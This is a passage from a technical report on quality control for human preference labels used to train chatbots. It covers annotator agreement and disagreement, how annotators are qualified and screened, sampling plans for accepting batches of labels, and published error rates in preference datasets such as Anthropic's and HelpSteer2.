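Whether the two halves differ in consistency is also debatable. In this part of the study, the researchers measured consistency without repeated ratings, by comparing how much an annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. But Li and colleagues had deliberately included prompts at many levels of harm, so an annotator who carefully distinguishes mild self-harm prompts from severe ones may look less consistent than one who rates them all 90. This could explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings.

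Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many preference labels probably rest on stable preferences, "particularly those involving clear quality differences between responses". They leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would produce a better reward model. Their evidence best supports the narrower claim that some labels carry little information about what people value, and that a developer can't identify those labels without repeating items.

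Their practical advice does not depend on the disputed figures. They suggest that 5 to 8% of each annotator's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between. For 10,000 labels from five annotators at $0.50 each, 500 repeats would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Repeats add proportionally more work for a crowd, because each person needs at least 15 to 20 of them for a usable estimate. Someone who labels only 40 items would spend almost half as much time again on repeats. Repeats also can't show that an annotator consistently reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer means "practical". Interviews with annotators or comparisons between groups would be better ways to find this.

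### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets. MultiPref has four labels for each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. The researchers counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were divided, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

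The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. Some people wanted a full explanation and others a short one. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% respectively, and differences in taste, for instance over a poem, to 14% and 22%. In about a fifth of each sample, the user's request was unclear and the two answers interpreted it differently. People also disagreed about refusals in a fifth of the MultiPref sample, where both answers declined all or part of the request in different ways.

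Factual mistakes and other errors in the answers played a part in only 14% and 24% of the samples. These cases matter most for the medicines item, since one annotator may notice an error that another misses, or both may notice it but differ over how serious it is.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. They inferred the causes from the texts, without asking the annotators. Three of them checked the categories on only 50 further pairs from each dataset, and their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, was 0.59 and 0.58. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but errors would have to be several times more common than the team found to account for most of the disagreement.

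Li and colleagues' harm ratings show a similar pattern. People disagreed most about prompts of intermediate or fairly high harm, and those with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings. But personal characteristics alone explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or about 7% when the researchers included combinations of characteristics, so knowing who the annotators are leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

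Discarding disagreement between annotators affects training. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority choice did not solve this. A reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer was better at recognising the pairs that annotators disagreed on.

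### Agreement as an alarm

The best reason to measure agreement is that developers can use a low or falling figure to decide where to look for problems. In the HelpSteer2 project, the first round of helpfulness scores had a weighted kappa of 0.465. The company that supplied the labels then had at least two people review each label, and kappa rose to 0.706. The low initial value was a good reason to review the labels, but the increase doesn't prove that they became more accurate, since reviewers can also bring labels into line with their own views.

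Agreement works best as an alarm when the developer tracks the same statistic on comparable items over time. If 500 items a week receive two labels each, a true agreement rate of 73% will usually produce weekly figures between 69% and 77%. A drop to 71% would be within that range, but a drop to 60% after a guideline change would suggest that annotators are reading a clause differently. Agreement can also expose an annotator who clicks at random, because that person will match others only half the time even on easy items.

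In each case the next step is to read the items. The developer may find an unclear clause, a careless annotator or a question on which people reasonably differ, and only the first two need correcting. As Coyne points out, agreement statistics suit labels that extend the developer's judgement or report a fact, but not those that represent a population's views or settle a question by authority.

A fixed threshold can do harm in those cases. Suppose 100 annotators all agree on half of the items. On the other half, 70 consistently prefer a warm tone and 30 a plain one. Average agreement is 79%. The 30 who prefer a plain tone agree with other annotators only about 65% of the time, so a rule that removes anyone below 70% will exclude all of them. Agreement then rises to 100%, and the records show a successful quality check, although nobody made a mistake. A reward model trained on the remaining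 labels would learn that users want a warm tone, with no sign that 30% of the original group preferred a plain one.

Dropping items on which annotators disagree causes a different problem, because the reward model gets no examples of such questions but still scores answers to them when a user asks one. A developer can avoid both problems by applying agreement thresholds only where the guideline or a fact decides the answer. If 70 people choose the warm answer and 30 the plain one, the item can then stay in the batch with both numbers recorded.

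## How can annotators be qualified?

Agreement figures are hard to interpret without knowing whether the annotators could judge the items. A reviewer therefore also needs to know who the annotators were and what evidence the developer had that they could do the work.

### What counts as competence

IEC 61508 requires competence but does not specify how to assess it. According to Process Engineering's *Briefing*, the first edition made competence mandatory only for functional safety assessments, and the second extended the requirement to every defined activity.

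*Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and two professional bodies, suggests that employers divide each role into activities, set criteria for them and assess people against the criteria. Competence includes training, experience, knowledge of the relevant hazards and a willingness to admit one's limits. HSE warns that competence may not transfer between similar jobs. A programmer who writes good software for a car's engine may not know how a computer-controlled suspension can fail. Likewise, an annotator who reliably spots invented flight prices may miss a dangerous dose.

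HSE also advises employers not to accept a certificate in place of their own assessment. The reason, according to Generowicz (2013) in *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety*, is that an exam can test whether engineers can calculate a probability of failure, but is not a practical way to test whether they can inspect software or write complete requirements. Annotators are easier to examine, because the test can consist of the same comparisons they would judge at work. But candidates who know they are taking a test may be more careful than they would be late on a working day.

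Generowicz describes two ways of certifying engineers that would also suit different kinds of labelling guideline. Some bodies set a fixed exam so that everyone who passes shares one interpretation of the standards. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, lets course providers write their own exams because it accepts that many questions in functional safety have no single correct answer. A fixed exam would suit a prescriptive guideline, which asks all annotators to apply the same interpretation. If a developer wants annotators' own views, an exam can test only whether they understood the question.

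### How OpenAI chose annotators for InstructGPT

For InstructGPT, OpenAI recruited candidates through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues assessed them in four ways:

1. Candidates flagged sensitive content in a set of prompts and answers, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers had labelled the same set and measured how often the candidates agreed with them.
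2. Candidates ranked several answers to each prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote demonstrations for a few sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced answer. The researchers scored each demonstration from 1 to 7 and calculated an average for each candidate.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it used this question to look for a team with broad coverage.

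The "soft" cutoffs were 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations. The researchers made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised data, so even an assessor with all the scores could not confirm that a particular candidate should have passed.

The effect of a 75% cutoff also depends on the length of the test. A candidate who would agree with the researchers on 70% of all possible comparisons has a 42% chance of reaching 75% on a test of 20 comparisons, but only a 16% chance on a test of 100. If the same candidate can take three different 20-comparison tests, the chance of passing at least one is 80%. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how many comparisons the tests contained or whether candidates could retake them.

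None of the four tests was designed to measure factual knowledge. A candidate could presumably pass them all without being able to tell which answer about the medicines was right.

Later models have less documentation. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers document their alignment work, found no further information about selecting annotators for GPT-4 and follow-up work.

### Selecting people who agree with the developer

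Two of OpenAI's tests rewarded candidates for agreeing with its researchers. If a developer hires only people who share its judgements, their labels will seem to confirm those judgements. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier paper by OpenAI researchers, describes a related problem, calling it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned the workers' judgements, but not that those judgements capture what the developer cares about.

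Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a second, unscreened group of annotators from the same vendors. This group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened annotators did. The researchers also split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on.

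The results therefore do not seem to depend much on particular individuals or on the screening. However, both experiments could miss a weakness shared by contractors from these vendors, such as difficulty spotting medical errors.

The objection is much weaker if the annotators' role is extension, in which they judge as the developer would. The test should then measure agreement with the developer, but the developer cannot cite the resulting labels as independent support for its views. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method aligns a model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers. That group was not a cross-section of users. Of the 19 annotators who answered a voluntary survey, three-quarters were under 35, and most came from Southeast Asia or the United States.

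For factual questions, a screening test should grade annotators against a reference work rather than by their agreement with the developer's staff.

### What panels of physicians add

A developer can also hire people who have already passed professional exams, such as physicians. Several research teams have measured how much physicians agree when they judge medical answers, mostly to evaluate models rather than to train them.

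Physicians seem to agree more on whether an answer is correct than on how difficult a question is. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged answers from five models to 200 questions. Pairs of physicians gave the same verdict 84.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.61. Their ratings of question difficulty had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.21.

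The criterion made an even greater difference in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026). Four board-certified physicians, with an average of nearly 12 years' experience, rated summaries of patients' health. The intraclass correlation of their ratings, which is 1 for perfect consistency and about 0 for none, was 0.65 for whether a summary was relevant and −0.09 for whether it was justifiable. The 0.65 applies to the average of the four physicians' scores. For a single physician it is about 0.32, which is the relevant figure for a developer who buys one label per item.

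Replacing individual physicians may not reduce disagreement much. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed physicians' judgements in HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 dataset for evaluating medical answers. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Adding details about the patient might therefore help a developer more than finding more senior physicians, although these avoidable problems explained only about 3% of the variance.

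Members of panels that establish the correct answer for medical images also disagree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) examines 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists labelled independently. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, all five saw the condition in 32 cases, all five ruled it out in 200, and they were divided on the other 268. Because a majority vote would hide these divisions, the panel's record should include its size, the individual votes and the rule for combining them. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) found that experts often differed more from one another than models did from the experts' consensus, which is another reason to keep the individual judgements.

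Readers also can't infer much about an annotator's experience from the word "physician". In *SafeMed-R1* (2026), 160 physicians reviewed questions and answers for a medical model, and 47% were in their first or second year of residency. A first-year resident may be able to spot a common drug interaction but not an error in specialist cancer treatment.

Some teams report more about how well their physicians matched the task. *LiveClin* (2026) lists its 239 physicians by specialty, including 63 in general internal medicine or geriatrics but only three in endocrinology. A second physician inspected each label, and the pair settled 91.4% of cases in the first round. That figure is not comparable with the agreement rates above, because the second physician was checking an existing label and may have been inclined to accept it. In *AI Consilium* (2026), six physicians judged only cases from their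 own clinical fields. An assessor could check this by comparing each case's topic with the specialty of the physician who judged it.

### When contractors judge outside their expertise

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini could no longer skip questions outside their expertise. They worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. According to Android Authority, the old instructions told them to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. The new instructions told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a specialised cardiology question, which a contractor without a scientific background could previously have skipped.

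Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* explains that contractors had to add a note when they lacked the relevant knowledge. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it involved harmful content that required a special consent form. Google responded that the ratings had no direct impact, so the reports do not establish that uninformed judgements made Gemini worse.

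The change still conflicts with HSE's guidance, which tells employers to assign people only work they have been assessed as competent to do, and to let them refuse anything else. The new rule could work if contractors rated clarity and accuracy separately, since someone without medical training can tell whether an explanation is clear. It is riskier if they give one overall preference, because a contractor might choose answer A about the medicines for being well written. The note would then help only if the developer used it to remove or recheck the label.

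### When the qualified person is not the one working

A qualification record is also worthless if somebody else does the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a messaging group that offered "verified" accounts, supposedly based in the United States, Canada and the Philippines, on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelance annotators. A man with a Kenyan phone number also wanted somebody in Spain to open an account for him. Companies such as Outlier usually check identity by linking an account to a phone number, an address, an identity document and a tax number. These checks establish who opened the account, but not who uses it later. If a pharmacist passes a test and then sells the account, the records may show no sign of the change.

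Similar problems affect expert networks, companies that put clients in touch with specialists. *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that these networks are adding screening and identity checks, including questions designed to expose AI avatars. Annotators whose identity has been confirmed may still use AI to do the judging. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some contractors who trained OpenAI's models lost their jobs for this.

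Checking annotators more thoroughly means collecting more personal data. Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to AI developers, faced at least seven class-action lawsuits in 2026 after a data breach. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers. One lawsuit alleges that Mercor unlawfully shared applicants' background checks with its partners. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about how Outlier monitors its workers. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), Scale AI rejected the complaints, saying that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them, and regulators have not established wrongdoing.

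These cases concern privacy and are not evidence that the annotators lacked skill, but they give a developer a reason to keep identity documents out of the labelling record. The developer could instead record the date, method and result of each identity check, and let an assessor examine a small sample of the evidence under supervision.

### What can change after the test

A certificate shows what somebody could do on the day of the test. HSE notes that a test taken straight after training may measure short-term memory, and that experienced people can slip into bad habits without noticing. It therefore recommends that every assessment have an expiry date. STFC's *SC40*, a safety code from a British research organisation, for example, requires functional safety training at least every five years. That would be far too long for a labelling guideline that changes several times a year. China's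 rule of re-examining annotators after a significant change suits such a guideline better.

Working conditions can also affect the performance of people who have all the necessary knowledge. HSE lists fatigue, stress and pressure to cut corners among the possible causes of poor performance. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, describes time pressure, inadequate training and unpaid training time.

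*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a way to investigate such effects, focusing on psychological strain. It hypothesizes that annotators under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional comfort. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. The share of comforting choices in the whole dataset would then rise by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, for example from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this bias, and agreement statistics might not reveal it. Nobody has yet measured the effect in preference labelling.

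The framework's pilot study is a plan without results, so it has not shown that strain or fatigue changes preference labels. The study would give 200 prompts to three versions of an open model, Tülu 3 8B, and measure features such as how early each answer offers emotional support. This would test whether the measurements are reliable and whether they differ between types of prompt and stages of training, but it would not observe annotators or establish what caused any differences. In the preference-training stage, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the new comparisons, so human fatigue could not have directly affected those ratings.

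The framework's suggestions about what to record are more immediately useful. They include the length of each session, the gaps between judgements and the share of distressing prompts an annotator has recently seen. These are only rough indicators of fatigue or strain, and most public evidence of psychological harm comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot answers. Still, a developer could use these records to check whether annotators' choices drift during long sessions, after allowing for changes in topic, model and guideline.

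### A record that an assessor could check

HSE recommends that an assessment record include the criteria the person met, the context, any restrictions, the period of validity and the assessor's name. It also expects companies to satisfy themselves that their suppliers' staff are competent, and to audit the suppliers' checks where practicable. A developer who buys labels from a vendor should therefore be able to obtain the assessment details for the vendor's annotators.

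The table adapts this advice to annotators who judge the accuracy of medical answers. The numbers are examples, since no standard prescribes them.

| Entry | Example | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Test content | 100 comparisons about medicines, with correct answers from a named reference work | Whether a sample of the answers matches the reference work, and whether the test covers the current guideline |
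| Pass mark | 90 out of 100, with no more than two attempts | Whether the developer fixed the mark in advance and recorded every attempt |
| Retest interval | Six months, or sooner if the medical rules change | Whether anyone continued to label after their result expired |
| Task match | A pharmacist who may judge adult doses but must skip children's doses | Whether the topics of the labelled items fall within these limits |
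| Working conditions | Sessions of up to four hours, with no loss of pay for skipping an item | Whether platform logs and payment records agree |
| Identity | A check at registration and at random times during the work | Whether the vendor can link a sample of annotator codes to completed checks |

An assessor can use each annotator's code to match this record to the labels. In a batch of 600 medical comparisons, for example, a short program could count the labels made by people who held a valid medical qualification at the time. If only 420 labels met that condition, the developer would have to obtain new labels for the other 180 or stop describing them as expert judgements.

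## How many labels must be checked before a batch is accepted?

Qualified annotators still make mistakes, so a developer also has to check their labels. Rechecking a whole batch of 10,000 comparisons would cost about as much as labelling it, so developers usually check a sample. The sample size depends on the claim the developer wants to support. If a reviewer checks 59 randomly chosen labels and finds no errors, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong. To claim that fewer than 0.1% are wrong, the reviewer would have to check about 3,000 labels and find no errors. Both sample sizes are valid only if the reviewer catches every wrong label and each label is either right or wrong, and preference labels often don't meet that second condition.

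### From the pilot to the corrected batch

A sample check comes late in the process. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, recommend working in small batches and checking each one before starting the next, beginning with a pilot. Project staff first label a few difficult items, and then the intended annotators try the same task. The second trial is needed because staff may rely on knowledge that the guideline leaves out. For the question about combining two medicines, a pilot might show that annotators don't know which reference work to consult.

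Once the main work starts, the developer can mix in gold items to test the annotators. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a gold item for preference data needs a clear answer and must look like the other items. If people split evenly on an item, a "wrong" choice doesn't show carelessness, and if the item looks unusual, annotators can be careful only on that item. In an experiment with 90 people, ordinary-looking gold items separated accurate from inaccurate annotators better than items that contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option".

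Gold items are good at catching people who click at random. With 20 gold items and a pass mark of 16, someone who guesses every answer has a 0.6% chance of passing. But someone who pays attention to four items in five and guesses the rest gets about 90% of clear items right and has a 96% chance of passing. Liu and colleagues expect annotators whose bonus depends on passing to reduce their effort until they are only fairly likely to pass, so extra gold items help less than ordinary statistics would suggest. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold items.

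They choose candidates for gold items by finding the pairs that a reward model ranks with the most certainty, and suggest that experts then review them. That review is essential for medical items, because a reward model that has learned to favour confident answers could, with high certainty, rank a confident but wrong answer above a better one.

The developer also collects labels from several annotators for some or all items. If the annotators disagree, *adjudication* turns their labels into one by majority vote, an expert's decision, or a statistical model that gives some annotators more weight. In their survey, Klie and colleagues recommend publishing the individual labels as well, so a reviewer can see what the adjudication removed.

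An *expert audit* comes next, in which someone who did not produce the labels judges a random sample. The auditor should not see the original choice, which could influence the verdict. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), four people relabelled pairs from Anthropic's data in shuffled order, without seeing the original labels. Two of the four were the researchers themselves. They concluded that biases towards long or flattering answers were "not uncommon" in the original labels.

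The last control is correction, and its effect is easy to overestimate. If an auditor finds 8 errors in a sample of 230 and corrects them, the other 9,770 labels probably still contain about 340 errors. The developer has to find out what caused the 8 errors, correct similar items throughout the batch, and then draw a new sample.

### Estimating errors without known answers

With repeated labels, a developer can estimate how often each annotator is wrong without any gold items. Suppose three people label the same comparisons. Annotators 1 and 2 agree on 82% of them, and each agrees with annotator 3 on 66%. If every comparison has a right answer and the three make their mistakes independently, these figures fit accuracies of 90%, 90% and 70%:

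0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66

Accuracies of 10%, 10% and 30% would produce the same agreement, so the developer also has to assume that annotators do better than chance.

The *Dawid-Skene model*, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, extends this reasoning to many annotators and to different kinds of mistake. A program usually fits it in four steps:

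1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional true label.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional ones, and make a table of how often that person gives each label when a particular label is true.
3. Use these tables to recalculate the probability of each possible true label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

For step 3, the formula is:

P(true label is t) ∝ π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × C₂(t, y₂) × …

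Here π(t) is how common the label t is overall, y₁ is the first annotator's label, and C₁(t, y₁) is the probability, from that annotator's table, that they give y₁ when t is true. Suppose two annotators with 70% accuracy choose label A and one with 90% accuracy chooses label B. A majority vote picks A, but if both labels are equally common, the model gives B a probability of 62%.

The calculation assumes that each item has a true label. In the earlier example of 100 annotators who split 70 to 30 over tone on half of the items, the model would treat the majority's choices as true and estimate the other 30 people's accuracy at 50%, no better than a coin toss. It would therefore give their labels no weight. It would also rate a pharmacist as less reliable for contradicting a mistake about medicines that the other annotators share.

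Measuring item difficulty doesn't solve this. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares Dawid-Skene, which has no such measure, with GLAD, which gives each annotator one ability score and each item one difficulty score. GLAD could treat a question of taste as a hard item, but it would still estimate a single right answer.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied a Dawid-Skene model to two preference datasets. The model assumes a "latent true preference", which they describe as a statistical summary of conflicting labels rather than an objectively correct answer. Annotators' average reliability was 0.65 in MultiPref and 0.62 in HelpSteer2. These figures are averaged over three possible labels (A, B or a tie) and measure how well annotators matched the answers the model inferred.

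The HelpSteer2 figure is especially hard to interpret because the dataset has no annotator codes. The researchers used each label's position in the list instead, so each of their six "annotators" may combine the work of many people. Even in MultiPref, the lowest scores came mainly from people who had labelled very few items, so those scores are a poor reason for removing anyone.

The model also left fewer comparisons for training. In MultiPref, a simple average of the votes produced ties on 12% of pairs, while the model produced ties on 29%. Huang and colleagues dropped the ties because their training method needs a preferred answer. Some of the dropped pairs were probably noise, but on others, people may have had firm and opposite views.

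One person's labels can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs with similar prompts, although similar prompts can deserve different scores.

### What dataset papers report

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych also examined how often researchers used such controls. They used a November 2022 list on Papers With Code to select 591 papers that introduced text datasets at leading language-technology conferences. In 298 of them, people had labelled or written the data. The table gives approximate shares of the papers with human annotation.

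| What the paper reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The labelling scheme, the interface or the guidelines, in some form | 60% |
| Agreement between annotators | 52% |
| A separate validation step | 41% |
| A pilot | 22% |
| Training for annotators | 18% |
| An estimated error rate | 18% |
| Gold items | 9% |
| Substandard quality control overall | 30% |

A paper was rated "substandard" if it reported no agreement, validation, inspection, error rate or other control, except perhaps combining several labels. One researcher made all the judgements, though he went through the papers several times. Dataset creators may have used controls they did not report. Klie and colleagues still consider their figures optimistic, because the list favoured popular datasets.

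These counts describe an earlier period, and few of the papers can have concerned chatbot preferences. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a newer survey, has a similar figure for training. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported training for 18.7% of the tasks and released guidelines for 34.1%. In a test on 41 papers, Gemini matched the agreed answers about as well as human readers matched one another. Reporting was worse for human evaluation of model output than for dataset creation. There seems to be no comparable count for preference datasets.

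Even papers that report an error rate often give weak evidence for it. In the older survey, the median sample was 200 items, and no paper gave a statistical reason for its sample size. For TACRED, a dataset about relationships between people, organisations and other things named in a text, the creators checked 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later checked the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. A random sample of 300 with 6.7% errors has a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 10%, so chance can't explain the gap. The two groups probably differed in what they noticed or counted as an error. A larger sample would not have helped with that, although Klie and colleagues present the gap as a reason to use larger samples.

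### A plan for accepting or rejecting a batch

If 5% of the labels in a large batch are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 59 contains no errors is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. This is where the sample size of 59 at the start of this section comes from. In general, the number of labels needed in an error-free sample is about three divided by the error rate the developer wants to rule out. The table gives the sample sizes for a very large batch at 95% confidence.

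| Claim | No errors found | One error found |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% are wrong | 59 | 93 |
| Fewer than 1% are wrong | 299 | 473 |
| Fewer than 0.1% are wrong | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |

Batch size has little effect on the number of checks needed unless the sample is a large share of the batch. Supporting a claim that fewer than 0.1% of labels are wrong takes about 2,600 error-free checks for a batch of 10,000 and about 3,000 for a batch of a million.

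A developer who accepted a batch only after 59 clean checks would reject a lot of good work. If 2% of the labels were wrong, which the developer might consider acceptable, the batch would fail 70% of the time. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, address this with *acceptance sampling*, a method from manufacturing. The developer begins by choosing four numbers, shown here with the more relaxed of the paper's two settings:

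- **Acceptable error rate (pa):** 2%.
- **Unacceptable error rate (pr):** 5%.
- **Producer's risk (α):** a 5% chance of rejecting a batch with the acceptable rate.
- **Consumer's risk (β):** a 20% chance of accepting a batch with the unacceptable rate.

A *sampling plan* consists of a sample size n and a limit c. The developer accepts the batch if the number of errors in the sample, X, is no greater than c. The plan has to satisfy two conditions:

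P(X ≤ c, if the error rate is pa) ≥ 1 − α

P(X ≤ c, if the error rate is pr) ≤ β

For the batch of 10,000 comparisons, checking 230 labels and allowing up to 8 errors meets both requirements. A batch with 2% errors passes 96% of the time, and one with 5% errors passes 18% of the time. The paper calls the range between these two rates the indifference zone, where either accepting or rejecting the batch is tolerable. A batch with 3.5% errors passes 59% of the time.

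The share of accepted batches that are bad differs from the consumer's risk because it also depends on how good the annotators are. Suppose 20 of every 100 batches have 5% errors and the rest have 2%. About 5% of the accepted batches will then be bad. If 80 of every 100 have 5% errors, 43% of the batches accepted under the same plan will be bad. An assessor therefore needs the rejection record as well as the plan.

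Klie and colleagues calculate that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval, but the developer learns only whether to accept the batch, not its precise error rate. The largest reduction comes from *sequential sampling*, in which the reviewer checks one item at a time and stops once the result is clear enough. In a simulation on a dataset with 6.4% errors, using stricter limits of 1% and 3%, sequential sampling took about 92 checks on average, while a single fixed sample took 585. The reduction was much smaller for a dataset with 2% errors, which lay in the indifference zone between the two limits.

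The reviewer has to choose the items at random. Even a random sample of the whole batch can miss a problem in a small part of it. In the earlier medical example, annotators preferred the faulty answer in 25 of the 90 comparisons that included one. A sample of 230 has a 56% chance of containing none of those 25. A developer worried about medical errors should sample the medical items separately or check them all.

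### Reviewers who miss errors

The acceptance sampling paper treats the reviewer's verdicts as correct. But if the reviewer notices only four errors in five, a batch with 6% wrong labels appears to have an error rate of 0.8 × 6% = 4.8%. It would then pass a rule that rejects batches above 5%, such as China's rule for safety items, even if the reviewer read every label. With the plan of 230 checks, the chance of accepting this batch rises from 6% to 22%.

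Missed errors also weaken a clean result. The same reviewer would need 74 clean checks instead of 59 to support a claim that fewer than 5% of labels are wrong, and about 3,740 instead of 3,000 to support a claim of fewer than 0.1%.

Reviewers can also reject labels that are right. If s is the share of wrong labels that a reviewer catches and f is the share of right labels that the reviewer rejects by mistake, then:

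observed error rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

If a reviewer catches 80% of errors (s) and wrongly rejects 2% of correct labels (f), a batch with 6% errors appears to have 6.7%. A batch with only 0.1% errors appears to have 2.1%, and about 96% of the labels the reviewer rejects are correct. Showing that a batch has fewer than 0.1% errors therefore requires an almost perfect reviewer as well as a large sample.

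The developer can estimate s by planting known errors among the items under review. If the reviewer catches 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. If the observed error rate is 4.8%, the true rate could then be between 5.3% and 7.2%. This range doesn't account for sampling error or for correct labels that the reviewer rejected. Planted errors work for medical facts and clear guideline rules, but they can't be used for a choice between two equally accurate answers, because neither choice is an error.

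### Why a label error rate is not a safety integrity level

A batch's label error rate can equal a failure rate in functional safety, but the two measure different things. The pressure valve, a SIL 2 function, may fail on about one demand in 150, so 0.7% is its probability of failing when it is needed. For a batch of labels, 0.7% is the share that are wrong.

The valve's figure is the probability that a safety function fails when needed, while the label figure is the share of records that a reviewer would reject. No fixed formula converts one into the other, because the effect of wrong labels on a model depends on how the model learns from them. The label figure also gives every error the same weight. In the medical example above, the 25 wrong labels are 0.25% of the batch but 28% of the 90 comparisons that could have taught the model to avoid medical errors.

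A misleading guideline clause is also a systematic fault, and engineers generally can't calculate a failure rate for systematic faults. Checking more labels makes the estimate of the label error rate more precise, but that estimate is still not the probability that the chatbot will give dangerous advice.

### Measured errors in preference data

Most published error rates for preference data come from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, and they depend heavily on who decided what counted as an error. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare pairs of similar records that seemed to conflict and identify which label, if either, was wrong. For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three people checked whether the preferred answers in 50 examples were accurate. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a model disagreed with in Anthropic's data and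 in TL;DR, a dataset of preferences between summaries.

| Data | Who decided | What counted as an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,490 random training records from Anthropic's data (Song and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | A label at fault in a conflicting pair | 14.9% |
| Random test records from Anthropic's data (Song and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | A label at fault in a conflicting pair | 18.4% |
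| 50 examples from Anthropic's data (*Wait, that's not an option*) | Three people | An inaccurate preferred answer | Over 40% |
| Anthropic's data (*RLTHF*) | A model | A label that the model disagreed with | 25% |
| TL;DR (*RLTHF*) | A model | A label that the model disagreed with | 20% |

The figure of over 40% is not a label error rate, because an annotator can correctly prefer an inaccurate answer when the other one is worse. The 50 examples also came from a filtered set and may not be typical.

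Gemini's verdicts are also open to question. When Song and colleagues gave the pairs from their test audit to two other models, all three models agreed on only 48% of them. Gemini had confirmed 191 errors in the test data. At least one of the other two models confirmed 118 of these, and both confirmed 38. The models differed mainly in how strict they were, so the share of labels found to be wrong depends a good deal on which model a developer uses.

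Their method is more convincing as a way to find suspicious labels. It measures how the probability a language model assigns to a recorded choice changes when the model first sees similar comparisons with their labels. Gemini assessed 8,485 training records that the method had flagged and found fault with 32.4% of them, over twice the rate for random records. A developer could use the method to decide which labels people should read first. The flagged records can't be used to estimate how many errors the whole dataset contains, because the method selects records that look wrong.

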